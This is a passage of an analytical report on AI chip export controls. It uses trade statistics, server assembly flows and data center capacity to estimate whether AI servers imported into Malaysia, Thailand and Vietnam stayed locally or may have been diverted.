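Thai imports nearly doubled in May 2025, the month of the AI Diffusion Rule deadline, then immediately fell back to their earlier level. Imports for April and May together were about $1.4 billion above the usual rate. The Thai pattern fits a rush before the deadline better than the Malaysian one does, because nothing in the rest of 2025 suggests that Thai demand stayed high. A single large delivery could also have produced the spike.

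The spike also distorts the growth rates for 2026. Imports in May 2026 were down 6.6% on a year earlier, although they were the highest of any month listed for that year. Imports in July 2026 were up 71.1% on a year earlier but still below the May 2025 level. The dollar values are a clearer guide. Thailand imported nearly $2 billion a month from April to July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a month in the second half of 2025. Some of that increase may reflect higher memory prices rather than more machines.

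In the same table, Thailand's imports of electronic circuits, mostly chips, rose 141.8% to $38.5 billion in the first seven months of 2026. That was an increase of about $22.6 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for computers and parts. Memory for disk drives and servers could explain much of the increase, as could components for Thailand's other electronics factories. But this category would also include GPUs shipped as loose chips, and might include some GPU boards, so an analyst who tracks only computers could miss most of Thailand's AI hardware. The next step would be to check a breakdown by supplier and six-digit code.

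### How much Thai data centers could hold

As of February 2026, Thailand had 42 data centers with 3,400 MW of IT power and about 750 billion baht ($22.2 billion) of investment, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). IT power is the electricity a data center can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Taken at face value, Thailand's IT power would be more than twice Malaysia's 1,400 MW.

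The 3,400 MW total almost certainly includes sites that are planned or half-built. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) called the 750 billion baht investment a pipeline, and Thailand's imports were too small for all of that capacity to be running. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so one megawatt can run roughly 70 servers, or 560 chips. At $34,000 a chip, Epoch AI's figure for a mostly Blackwell batch, those chips cost about $19 million. Chips for 3,400 MW would cost about $65 billion. Thailand imported $43 billion of computers and parts of all kinds from January 2024 to July 2026, including laptops and disk-drive components. Not every site is meant for AI, but ordinary servers also cost many millions of dollars per megawatt.

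The $22.2 billion investment figure works out to $6.5 million per megawatt across 3,400 MW, about a third of what the chips alone would cost in an AI data center. It must consist largely of buildings and power equipment, with tenants bringing most of the servers later. The same caution applies to approvals by Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to projects. DIGITIMES reported a round of data-center approvals worth $3.1 billion in January 2026. Subtracting that amount from server imports would wrongly assume that it had paid for the servers.

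If all the computers Thailand bought from Taiwan in 2023 and 2024 had been AI servers for local use, they would have needed roughly 300 MW. That is less than a tenth of the 3,400 MW, but a site approved in January 2026 cannot have housed a server imported in 2023. Without a figure for the capacity running at the end of 2024, the comparison is not evidence of whether the machines stayed in Thailand.

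Few individual buyers are known. Jing reported in *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* that the Japanese company Datasection ordered 587 servers with Nvidia B200 chips for a Thai data center. With the usual eight chips each, the servers would contain 4,696 GPUs worth about $160 million and draw a little over 8 MW. The extra imports of May 2025 alone would equal six or seven such orders.

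TikTok is potentially a far larger buyer. Reuters put its Thai investment this year at $24.61 billion, more than the February total for all 42 data centers and twice what Thailand spent on computers and parts from January to July, so TikTok must be planning to spend the money over several years. The figure also can't be used to forecast Nvidia imports, because TikTok's Thai business belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance and so needs a US license for advanced chips. It could rent capacity from another operator or buy less powerful hardware instead.

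Thailand's investment board says the main investors in its digital projects are American and its approved projects are transparent, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). The first claim can be checked against the effects of the November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned companies but not Datasection or Thai operators. An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to have the least trouble and other projects to face delays. If Americans do most of the buying, Thai imports should hold up in 2027. A steep fall would mean that others had been buying much of the hardware, though it wouldn't show whether those buyers were smugglers or Thai cloud companies waiting for paperwork.

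### What a Vietnamese import figure can mean

Vietnam imports so many electronics that AI servers would not show up in its headline numbers. Its imports of computers, electronics and components reached $102 billion by 15 December 2024, 21.4% (about $18 billion) more than a year earlier, according to VTV's *Computers, electronics and components lead imports in 2024*. More than half of the increase came from China, where one wouldn't expect a Vietnamese buyer to get Nvidia servers.

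Most of these goods are for factories. Foreign-invested companies accounted for $240.7 billion of Vietnam's $380.8 billion of imports of all kinds in 2024, according to Vietnam Customs' *Statistics of Main Imports by Month*. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) found that the computer products Vietnam sells to the United States are mostly laptops and assembled circuit boards, including motherboards and memory modules. The boards share the code 8473.30 with graphics cards. Applying the Malaysian set of codes to Vietnam would therefore count a large trade in parts unrelated to AI servers.

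Six-digit trade data at least set an upper limit on Vietnam's imports under each server code. The World Bank's *Vietnam Trade* lists integrated circuits as the largest import, at $47.7 billion, and the fifth-largest product at $5.8 billion, apparently for 2023. None of the three server codes was in the top five, so each was below $5.8 billion. Vietnam could still have imported several billion dollars of AI servers, or none.

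Even with the American license requirement in force, an import of suspicious-looking hardware could be any of several things, most of them lawful:

| What the import was | License needed? | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers for an approved buyer | Yes, and the exporter has one | A license or a known project |
| Ordinary servers or less powerful chips | No | Model number, low price per unit |
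| Parts for a factory | Only if they contain controlled chips | A manufacturer as importer, matching exports |
| Controlled chips without approval | Yes, and the exporter has none | High price per unit, no plausible licensed buyer |

Price per unit is the most practical way to identify AI servers in shipment-level records. The GPUs in an eight-chip AI server cost $200,000 or more, while an ordinary office server usually costs a small fraction of that. The test works only if the declaration is honest, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to declare a cheaper model. A Vietnamese company with no publicly known license may still have one, because US law generally keeps license applications confidential.

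The license requirement should also have kept Vietnam's imports small. A cloud company could avoid licensing delays by building in Johor or Bangkok instead of Hanoi. Someone planning to send servers on to China could likewise route them through Malaysia or Thailand, because deliveries to those countries needed no license. Low Vietnamese imports would therefore be consistent with both honest buyers and smugglers choosing other countries.

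Vietnam has few AI data centers that could use such imports. The technology company FPT announced a $200 million "AI factory" with Nvidia, according to DHL. Even if FPT spent the whole sum on H100s at $25,000 each, it would get 8,000 chips, which would need about 10 MW of power. The purchase would equal only 0.2% of Vietnam's electronics imports in 2024. A smuggling operation five times as large would add 1% to those imports, well within the electronics industry's ordinary growth.

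### Whether "surge" is the right word

The closest comparison for Malaysia and Thailand uses each country's imports of computers and parts from all sources. Vietnam has no equivalent category, and its much broader one is included only to show the difference.

| | Malaysia | Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Taiwan, 2023 | under $1.14 billion | $1.8 billion | – |
| From Taiwan, 2024 | $4.9 billion | $3.9 billion (+121%) | – |
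| From all sources, 2024 | $14.7 billion | $15.0 billion | part of $102 billion of electronics (+21%), to 15 December |
| From all sources, 2025 | $25.4 billion (+72%) | $15.6 billion (+4%) | – |
| From all sources, January–July 2026 | – | $12.2 billion (+25%) | – |

Malaysia and Thailand imported almost the same amount in 2024, but AI hardware probably made up a smaller share of Thailand's total. Thailand's imports included more disk drive parts than Malaysia's, for a large domestic industry that exported $8.2 billion of storage units in 2023. In 2025, Malaysia's imports grew by $10.7 billion and Thailand's by $0.6 billion.

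Thailand's purchases from Taiwan grew 38-fold between 2022 and 2024, which can fairly be called a surge. Its imports of computers and parts did not surge in 2025, except in two months in the spring. Whether there was a surge in 2026 depends largely on what was in the shipments of electronic circuits. There is no comparable evidence of a surge in Vietnam. Its electronics imports grew fast, but that is what one would expect from a country that keeps adding electronics factories.

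### Why Washington named Thailand and not Vietnam

American officials have been much harsher about Thailand, at least in their regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security included it among the five countries in the November 2026 rule and described the group as having "an unacceptable risk of diversion". The rule's summary uses a weaker phrase, "higher-than-normal risk", and its opening explanation gives no figure for Thailand to support either description. The agency also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system. Reuters reported that Thailand's central bank expects the effect to be limited if Thai businesses can satisfy the Americans about their investments.

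Vietnam was probably left out of the group because it already needed a license as a D:1 country, so its absence is not evidence against diversion there. On paper Vietnam is now more restricted than Thailand, because the exclusion for American-owned companies is part of the five-country requirement. Microsoft could send servers to its own data center in Thailand without a license but might need one to send the same servers to Hanoi.

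President Trump's promise to take Vietnam off the restricted technology list could reverse that. If Vietnam left D:1 and BIS changed nothing else, exporters could ship advanced chips there without the license they now need for Thailand. BIS could prevent this, because the rule allows the commerce secretary to add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

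## Subtracting servers assembled in the region for export

Some of the imported hardware goes to factories in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam that turn chips, boards and half-built servers into complete machines for export, often to American cloud companies. Discussions of data centers and smuggling often omit this trade, but these exports must be subtracted from imports to estimate how much hardware went to local data centers or was diverted to China.

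In 2025, the United States bought $33.8 billion of computers from Vietnam and $20.8 billion from Thailand, according to Opportimes' *Imports of Chinese computers* (2026), which used US Commerce Department statistics. These totals also include laptops and disk drives, so servers account for only part of them.

### From board to rack

A server assembler may carry out each stage of its work in a different country. First, machines solder chips onto bare circuit boards. Workers then fit the finished boards, GPUs, memory and power supplies into a case and test the complete server, a stage the industry calls L10. At L11 they mount servers in a rack with network switches and cooling, and at L12 they test whole racks together with their software.

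| Stage | What the factory takes in | What it ships | Usual change of HS code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly | Bare boards, loose chips | Finished boards | 8534 and 8542 to 8473.30 or 8471.80 |
| Server assembly (L10) | Boards, memory, power supplies, cases | Complete servers | Mostly 8473.30 and 8471.80 to 8471.50 |
| Rack integration (L11) | Servers, switches, cabinets | Racks | Often none, 8471.50 throughout |
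| Rack testing (L12) | Racks | The same racks | None |

A stage of assembly creates an import entry only if its inputs come from abroad, and an export entry only if its product leaves the country. When a Johor factory sends boards it made to a rack plant next door, the transfer creates neither. If the finished rack then goes to a data center in Johor, Malaysia's trade records contain only the import of parts, and the rack should be counted among the installed machines.

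Malaysia has plants for every stage of server production up to the rack. Thailand makes circuit boards and exports complete servers. Vietnam also exports both boards and computers, but its public trade figures don't show how many servers leave with GPUs installed. Because Vietnamese factories need a US license for advanced chips, some assemblers may build servers there and add the GPUs elsewhere.

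### The main plants

Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company that builds servers for cloud providers, has the largest Malaysian operation of any Taiwanese server maker, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*. Its rack plant at Senai, in Johor, began mass production in 2023, and a line for server motherboards followed in 2024. Wiwynn broke ground on the motherboard plant in June 2022 and promised customers a single site for the whole process (Wiwynn, 2022). Two months later it put another NT$1.94 billion (about $65 million) into a new factory, according to Taipei Times (2022), which named Meta as a key customer. Wiwynn was raising its investment in Malaysia again in November 2026, according to Lee's *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment* (2026).

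Some of Wiwynn's racks may stay in the region. When Wiwynn opened the rack plant, it said the plant was partly a response to demand for cloud services in Southeast Asia. A buyer in Johor could therefore get a rack that was built from Taiwanese boards at a plant a few kilometers away.

Super Micro, an American server maker, began shipping from new capacity in Johor at the end of 2024. A job notice from July 2026, Supermicro's *Production Operator* (2026), describes work in Senai receiving components and assembling, testing and packing servers, so the site does real assembly. Local assembly doesn't guarantee that every server went to a lawful buyer, and US prosecutors have charged Super Micro staff in a diversion case.

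TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News, put Super Micro's new Johor output at up to 5,000 racks a month. These can't all have been AI racks. A rack with four eight-chip servers holds 32 GPUs, worth about $1.1 million at $34,000 each, so 5,000 such racks would contain $5.4 billion of chips. Malaysia's imports of all computers and parts averaged only about $2.1 billion a month in 2025. The newspaper's figure is probably the plant's capacity, or most of the racks contain ordinary servers.

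Under the November 2026 rule, Super Micro should qualify for the exclusion for American companies because its headquarters is in California. Wiwynn may need a license to bring advanced chips into Johor, even for servers it will send to Meta, unless another exception covers contract manufacturing.

Less is public about the plants in Thailand and Vietnam. MiTAC, another Taiwanese assembler, is expanding in Vietnam after a sharp rise in orders from US cloud customers (Lee, *AI server demand drives MiTAC to expand in Taiwan, Vietnam, and California*, 2026). Its competitor Wistron is spending more on factories in Southeast Asia (Lee, *Wistron expands US production to meet AI server demand*, 2026). In Thailand, the circuit-board maker GCE planned a $40 million expansion to supply servers with custom AI chips from the second half of 2026 (Wang and Chen, *PCB giant GCE expands Thailand plant phase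 2*), so the region's server industry doesn't depend only on Nvidia. None of these announcements gives the number of servers a plant produces, so they can't replace trade data in the subtraction.

### Where the exports go

Malaysia exported $5.16 billion of computers in 2023, according to OEC. The United States took $996 million, Singapore $681 million, Hong Kong $609 million, China $463 million and Australia $348 million. *Malaysia's Top 10 Exports*, by World's Top Exports, puts computers at 4.1% of the country's $375.8 billion of exports in 2025, or $15.4 billion, about three times the 2023 figure. *Malàisia*, by the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ, gives a share of 4.2%.

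The United States accounts for about a third of that increase. Malaysia's computer exports to the United States were $4.18 billion in 2025, about $3.2 billion more than in 2023, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Exports of machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers to United States*. Exports to all other countries grew by some $7 billion. Some of those machines presumably went to data centers in Singapore, Japan, Australia or Europe, but confirming that would take a breakdown by destination and six-digit code, not just annual totals.

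The American record of the same trade looks quite different, as Trading Economics' *United States Imports from Malaysia of Machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers* shows:

| Malaysia to the United States, 2025 | Computers (8471) | Parts (8473) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's export record | $4.18 billion | $1.59 billion | $5.77 billion |
| US import record | $1.05 billion | $5.42 billion | $6.47 billion |

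The totals are fairly close, and freight costs or shipments through other countries could explain the difference. But Malaysia seems to have recorded more than $3 billion of goods as computers that the United States recorded as parts. If the American classification is more accurate, Malaysian factories mainly send the United States boards and other components, and relatively few finished racks.

Official Malaysian figures for 2024 are similar in scale. The Star's *Malaysia, US trade rises to RM325.2bil in 2024, driven by E&E exports* (2025) reported that office machines and data-processing equipment made up 16.9% of Malaysia's electronics exports to the United States. That is about RM20 billion ($4.5 billion).

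According to US records of complete computers, Thailand's sales to the United States in 2025 were about 20 times Malaysia's, and Vietnam's were about 32 times Malaysia's. Disk drives inflate the Thai figure. Thailand sold $8.2 billion of them worldwide in 2023, but even if the United States had bought that amount in 2025, $12.6 billion of other computers would remain. That is more than ten times what Thailand earned from complete servers worldwide in 2023, so Thai server assembly has probably grown enormously, though some of the difference could be laptops or costlier drives.

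Vietnam sells mostly laptops under this heading, but it has also become a real server supplier. IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026) ranks it third in US server imports in the first seven months of 2026, behind Taiwan at $53.5 billion and Mexico at $46.9 billion. The blog puts Mexico's share at 40%, which leaves about $17 billion for Vietnam and every other country. The Mexican bank Banamex gave the two leaders lower shares for the first half of the year, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, which leaves almost 30% of the market for everyone else. On either set of figures, Vietnam's server sales to the United States were worth billions of dollars at most, far below its total computer exports.

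### A worked subtraction for Malaysia in 2025

The calculation subtracts only the imported content of the exported machines:

*what could have stayed = imports − exports × (1 − local share)*

The local share is the part of an exported machine's price that the factory and its Malaysian suppliers add, including wages and profit. It should be low for AI servers, because chips make up most of a server's price and a plant that cost $65 million can handle billions of dollars' worth of them. In Mexico, where the same Taiwanese companies assemble servers, the vast majority of inputs come from abroad, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers*. A local share of 10% is a reasonable starting assumption.

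But Malaysia's $25.4 billion of imports in 2025 covers only computers and computer parts. A Johor factory also buys memory chips, power supplies and cables, which enter under other codes. Because the $25.4 billion excludes these inputs, the calculation must not subtract them and should treat them like local value added. They could easily make up half the price of ordinary servers and disk drives, so it makes sense to try local shares of up to 50%.

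Choosing which exports to subtract is harder. One could subtract only computer sales to the United States, assuming these are the cloud companies' orders, or all computer exports. Parts should count too, but Malaysia's worldwide exports of computer parts aren't among its ten largest export products, so they were below about $6.4 billion, the value of the tenth. The last row uses that ceiling.

| Exports subtracted | Value | 5% local | 10% local | 30% local | 50% local |
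|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and parts to the US | $5.8 billion | $19.9 billion | $20.2 billion | $21.4 billion | $22.5 billion |
| All computers | $15.4 billion | $10.8 billion | $11.5 billion | $14.6 billion | $17.7 billion |
| All computers, plus the ceiling for parts | $21.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.8 billion | $10.1 billion | $14.5 billion |

At a local share of 10%, the value of imports that could have stayed in Malaysia ranges from $5.8 billion to $20.2 billion, depending on which exports are subtracted. Raising the local share from 5% to 50% changes this estimate by at most $10 billion. An analyst with limited time should therefore find out what Malaysia exported, and to whom, before refining the local share.

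The middle row at 10% gives $11.5 billion. Much of that is ordinary office equipment. Malaysia imported $3.35 billion of computers in 2023, mostly from China, and its offices and schools presumably still needed about as many in 2025. Subtracting those computers leaves roughly $8 billion of AI servers and related hardware that could have stayed in the country. The $8 billion would also include anything that smugglers took out without declaring it, or declared under a code outside this calculation.

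The change since 2023 also suggests that much of the hardware left again. Between 2023 and 2025, Malaysia's imports of complete computers grew by about $15 billion and its exports by about $10 billion. The country went from net exports of $1.8 billion to net imports of $2.9 billion. The figures for the two years come from different databases, so these differences are approximate, but an error of $1 billion or $2 billion wouldn't change the conclusion that far fewer machines can have stayed than the import figures alone imply.

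The proportions may have changed since 2025. Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026) reported that Malaysia's exports rose 37.1% and its imports 28.8% in the first ten months of 2026, and that electronics were the main contributor to October's record exports. Higher chip prices would raise both figures, so applying the 2025 result to 2026 would be rash without new data on computers.

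### Why the method fails for Thailand

The same calculation gives an impossible result for Thailand. The country imported $15.6 billion of computers and parts in 2025, and the United States alone bought $20.8 billion of computers from it. With a local share of 10%, those sales would have contained $3.1 billion more imported hardware than Thailand received, even without counting computers that stayed in the country.

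The result is probably negative because Thai factories make disk drives and server boards from chips, which Thailand records as electronic circuits. Adding those circuits to the imports would remove the negative result, but it would also count the chips for every phone, car part and appliance that Thailand makes. Vietnam's import category is broader still, so the problem is worse there. A reliable subtraction for either country would require records from individual factories. For now, the subtraction shows only that assembly for export is large enough to account for much of what the two countries import.

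### How the subtraction goes wrong

Goods that cross several borders are easy to count twice. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, according to S&P Global (2026), while also selling servers to the United States. The same GPUs can appear in both flows. In Southeast Asia, a Thai plant might import Taiwanese boards and sell the finished server to a data center in Johor. Adding Thai and Malaysian imports together would then count its chips twice. A single country's imports can also include the same hardware twice. If a Johor factory sells a server to a company in Singapore, which sends it back to Malaysia, Malaysia imports the hardware first as boards and then as a server. Subtracting only exports to the United States leaves this duplicate in the total.

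Changes of customs code can distort the subtraction in either direction. An analyst who counts only heading 8471 and assumes a 10% local share would subtract $3.8 billion for sales to the United States using Malaysia's figures, but $0.9 billion using American figures. False declarations distort the data in the same way as honest disagreements over classification. In June 2026 Malaysian customs announced that it had found 72 servers with AI chips, declared as computer parts, in an airport free zone, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

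Malaysia's statisticians separate re-exports from domestic exports, which are goods made or substantially changed in the country. Re-exports of all products rose from 19.4% of Malaysia's exports in 2024 to about 22.8% in 2025, according to figures from the Department of Statistics Malaysia. (The 2025 row in its annual table evidently stops at November, so the 2025 share adds December figures from the accompanying text.) Re-exports grew by 25%, while domestic exports grew by 2%.

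If a trader imports a finished server, relabels it and declares it as a domestic export, the local share is close to zero. Assuming 10% would then overstate the hardware left in Malaysia by $100 million for every $1 billion that passed through. That error is tolerable, but the bigger risk is mistaking the shipment for the output of a Johor factory.

The subtraction also treats every declared export as lawful. Hong Kong and China together took 21% of Malaysia's computer exports in 2023. At the same share, they would have received about $3.2 billion in 2025, and the calculation in the middle row of the table would have subtracted all of it as ordinary trade. Much of it may well have been disk drives and office computers, but any restricted AI servers among those exports would have been subtracted too, and an analyst looking for them in the remainder would have missed them.

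## Comparing Malaysia's imports with the data centers it has built

An AI server that stays in Malaysia needs a building, cooling and electricity, which can be traced without customs records. Subtracting exports and ordinary office computers from Malaysia's 2025 imports leaves roughly $8 billion of hardware that could have stayed in the country. Converting dollar values like this into megawatts shows whether Malaysian data centers had enough capacity for the machines.

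If the imported machines need more power than the new data centers can supply, some of them must have gone elsewhere or sat in storage. A surplus would not prove smuggling, because it could include lawful exports that the analyst failed to subtract. If the data centers can power all the imported machines, the machines may all be in Malaysia, but this isn't proof, because the data centers could contain other servers or be half empty.

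### How much capacity is operating

Johor had 94 MW of operating IT power in 2023 and 1,110 MW in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in Yaacob's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (2026). The latest figure was 24% higher than six months earlier, so Johor must have had about 900 MW at the end of 2025.

AMRO, a regional organization that monitors Asian economies, gives the best breakdown of data centers by state for 2024 in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), using data from the consultancy Knight Frank. Another consultancy, JLL, put national capacity at 1,025 MW at the end of 2025, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026*.

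| Date | Johor | Klang Valley (around Kuala Lumpur) | All Malaysia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 94 MW | – | – | Yaacob |
| 2024 | 397 MW | 107 MW | 505 MW | AMRO |
| End of 2025 | about 900 MW | – | 860–1,025 MW | Yaacob; AMRO; NewPages |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | – | – | Yaacob |
| November 2026 | – | – | about 1,400 MW | Teoh |

The rest of the country barely matters. Penang and Sarawak together had 1 MW in 2024.

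These counts are inconsistent. AMRO's lower figure for the whole country at the end of 2025, 860 MW, is below Cushman & Wakefield's for Johor alone. JLL's figures for Johor are also inconsistent with each other. Ong, in *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, reported 850 MW completed there by April 2026 but only 574 MW added over five years, although Johor had almost no capacity in 2020. The 574 MW figure may leave out some kinds of data center.

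Fortune (2025) put Johor's data center capacity at over 1,500 MW in 2024, nearly four times AMRO's figure. Fortune's total probably included unfinished sites, since AMRO's figures for existing and future capacity in Johor add up to about 1,300 MW.

The number of data centers is a poor guide to capacity. The Klang Valley had 37 of Malaysia's 54 data centers in 2024 but only about a fifth of the IT power, because most of its sites are smaller than 10 MW. Johor's 12 data centers had nearly all the remaining power. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts 187 data centers, 76 of them in Johor, but includes planned ones.

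### How much is under construction or only announced

Estimates of future capacity vary even more, mainly because consultancies define it differently. Cushman & Wakefield counts a project as under construction only once work has started on the site and the operator has announced an opening date. By that standard, Johor had 602 MW of the 1,039 MW under construction nationwide in the first half of 2026, and another 2,486 MW planned. JLL's April figure for Johor was 1,800 MW under construction. The version that NewPages carried gave 1,500 MW for Johor and 600 MW for Greater Kuala Lumpur.

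Knight Frank put Johor's data center pipeline at 8,542 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026), which warned buyers not to confuse announced capacity with usable capacity. DC Byte's *Johor* lists a "total supply" of 6,521 MW, which includes both operating data halls and early-stage projects.

The test would be worthless if it used one of these totals as the capacity available for servers. At 50 MW per $1 billion of servers, a rate the conversion below supports, 8,542 MW could hold about $170 billion of hardware, so no plausible import figure would look suspicious.

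### Who builds the halls and who fills them

The company that owns a data center often doesn't own the servers inside. DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international business of the Chinese operator GDS, rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install their own machines (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, based on DayOne's US share-offering filing). Two tenants, ByteDance and the American software company Oracle, provide nearly 85% of its revenue.

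DayOne had 962 MW in service in September 2026, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). That total covers ten markets, including Hong Kong and Finland, so it can't be treated as DayOne's capacity in Malaysia.

YTL's subsidiary YTL Power has doubled its planned capacity at Kulai, Johor, to 1,200 MW. Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand* attributed the increase to demand from Western operators. Another developer, Princeton Digital Group, has a 190 MW campus at Sedenak and plans a 200 MW site in Kulai by 2027, according to Bernama's *TNB Eyes 5,000 MW By 2035 To Support Malaysia’s Data Centre Expansion*.

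American cloud companies build their own data centers in Malaysia as well as renting them. Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in 2024, before its first three Malaysian data centers opened, and it now plans a cloud region in Johor Bahru. Google is preparing to use a lot of electricity. The national power utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), is developing new renewable capacity for it, according to The Star's *TNB to develop renewable energy capacity for Google* (2026). *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) named Microsoft and Google as the main drivers of the next wave of AI capacity. Much of that capacity had not yet opened in 2025, so it can't explain where that year's imports went.

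### What RM95.8 billion of approvals can buy

Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion (about $23 billion) of data-center investment in the first half of 2026. During the same six months, a little over 212 MW of data-center capacity opened in Johor.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks large AI data centers, puts the full cost of one gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and power connections for the other $12 billion. The approvals would therefore pay for about 600 MW of fully equipped AI data centers, or almost 2,000 MW without servers and network equipment. The second figure fits developers like DayOne better, because their tenants buy the servers. Both figures are several times the capacity that opened in those months.

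Bank loans are stronger evidence of construction than approvals. Hsiao (2026), *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, reports that DayOne had arranged RM30 billion (about $7.3 billion) in financing for Johor by October 2026. At $12 billion per gigawatt, that would build roughly 600 MW of data halls but leave nothing for chips.

### Converting dollars into megawatts

The conversion takes two steps:

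*import value ÷ price per server = number of servers*

*number of servers × power per server = megawatts needed*

Megaspeed's imports provide a benchmark for prices. Its $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware contained at least 136,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI, which again works out at about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, an eight-GPU server costs about $270,000 and a 72-GPU rack about $2.4 million. An eight-GPU server with older H100s costs $200,000.

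The power figure has to include switches and other IT equipment, for which Epoch AI adds 14%. This raises the figure for a server with eight B200 chips from 14 kilowatts to about 16. Epoch AI's estimate of 34,000 H100s on 50 MW for two DayOne buildings in Johor works out to about 12 kilowatts per eight-GPU server. A 72-GPU rack needs around 130 kilowatts before the 14% is added. DayOne's liquid cooling supports 130 kilowatts or more per cabinet, enough for such racks, according to the investor-research site Sacra.

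| Machine | Price | IT power, with switches | Power per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | $200,000 | 12 kW | 60 MW |
| Eight B200s | $270,000 | 16 kW | 59 MW |
| 72-GPU rack | $2.4 million | 150 kW | 62 MW |

The results are almost identical across chip models, because newer chips cost more and draw more power in roughly the same proportion. This is useful because customs data don't record which model was imported.

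Epoch AI's cost model gives a lower figure of 38 MW per $1 billion of hardware, based on $26 billion per gigawatt. Part of the difference is network equipment, which the model includes but which is mostly traded under other customs codes. A reasonable range is therefore 38 to 60 MW per $1 billion, with a middle case of 50 MW.

### One month: March 2025

Taiwan shipped $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, according to the narrower of the two data series in Tom's Hardware. If these were all eight-GPU servers at $270,000 each, the shipments contained about 6,900 servers with 55,000 GPUs, which would need about 110 MW. If they were all 72-GPU racks, there were about 780, which would need 117 MW. The low case gives 71 MW and the middle case 94 MW.

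Johor added an average of about 40 MW a month in 2025, so even in the low case, one month's shipments would have filled nearly two months' worth of new data halls. April's shipments were even larger. This doesn't show that any of the goods were diverted, because buyers were rushing to import before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, some of the goods were boards for Johor's server factories, and operators need time to install what they buy. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between the sale of a chip and its first use.

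A month is too short a period for this comparison because server deliveries and data hall openings both come in batches. Over two years, the deliveries largely even out.

### The two years 2024 and 2025

Malaysia imported about $40 billion of computers and parts in 2024 and 2025 combined. How much power those imports needed depends mainly on how many of the machines were later exported. The table uses three assumptions about exports and, in each case, subtracts about $3.35 billion a year for ordinary office computers.

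| Exports subtracted | Hardware left | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | $10 billion | 380 MW | 500 MW | 600 MW |
| Only computers and parts sold to the United States | $24 billion | 910 MW | 1,200 MW | 1,440 MW |
| None | $33 billion | 1,250 MW | 1,650 MW | 1,980 MW |

The $10 billion is the sum of the $8 billion left over in 2025 and about $2 billion for 2024. The 2024 amount is a rough estimate that assumes Malaysia's computer exports that year were halfway between their 2023 and 2025 levels. The first two rows again assume a local share of 10%.

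Johor's operating data center capacity grew by about 800 MW between 2023 and the end of 2025, and very little seems to have opened elsewhere in Malaysia. Servers that arrived in the last quarter of 2025 could also have gone into halls that opened in early 2026, which adds perhaps 100 MW. That makes about 900 MW of new capacity where the imported servers could have been installed.

Not all of that capacity was for AI. ByteDance has booked 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses, according to 杨, and such businesses use many ordinary servers. Epoch AI left the three oldest buildings at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor out of its AI estimate because the campus's second phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. That second phase had 240 MW in January 2026. The AI-ready capacity that opened in these two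 years was therefore probably between 240 MW and 900 MW.

After all computer exports are subtracted, the remaining imports match the new data center capacity if AI servers took up roughly 40% to 70% of it. That share is plausible for Johor, where developers have been building for AI and cloud companies. If AI servers used only the 240 MW at Nusajaya, even the low case would leave 140 MW of servers, worth almost $4 billion, without data center capacity.

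Subtracting only exports to the United States leaves more imports than Malaysia's new data centers could hold, even if every new hall were full of AI servers. But that row counts computers sold to other countries as still in Malaysia, and those exports exceeded $11 billion in 2025 alone. The row that subtracts no exports is useful mainly as a warning against comparing gross imports with data centers. That comparison makes hundreds of megawatts of machines appear to be missing when factories in Johor had assembled them and sold them abroad.

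The middle estimates thus show no surplus, but they could easily miss a large diversion. Fifty thousand Blackwell chips would be worth $1.7 billion and need about 100 MW. The published figures for Malaysia's total capacity at the end of 2025 differ by 165 MW, so smugglers could have moved that many chips out of the country without changing the result of this comparison.

The method is stronger when applied to one buyer, because an investigator can examine the buyer's orders and premises. US prosecutors did this in the Super Micro case, alleging that a company buying huge quantities of servers had nowhere to store or use most of them.

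### What satellites can see

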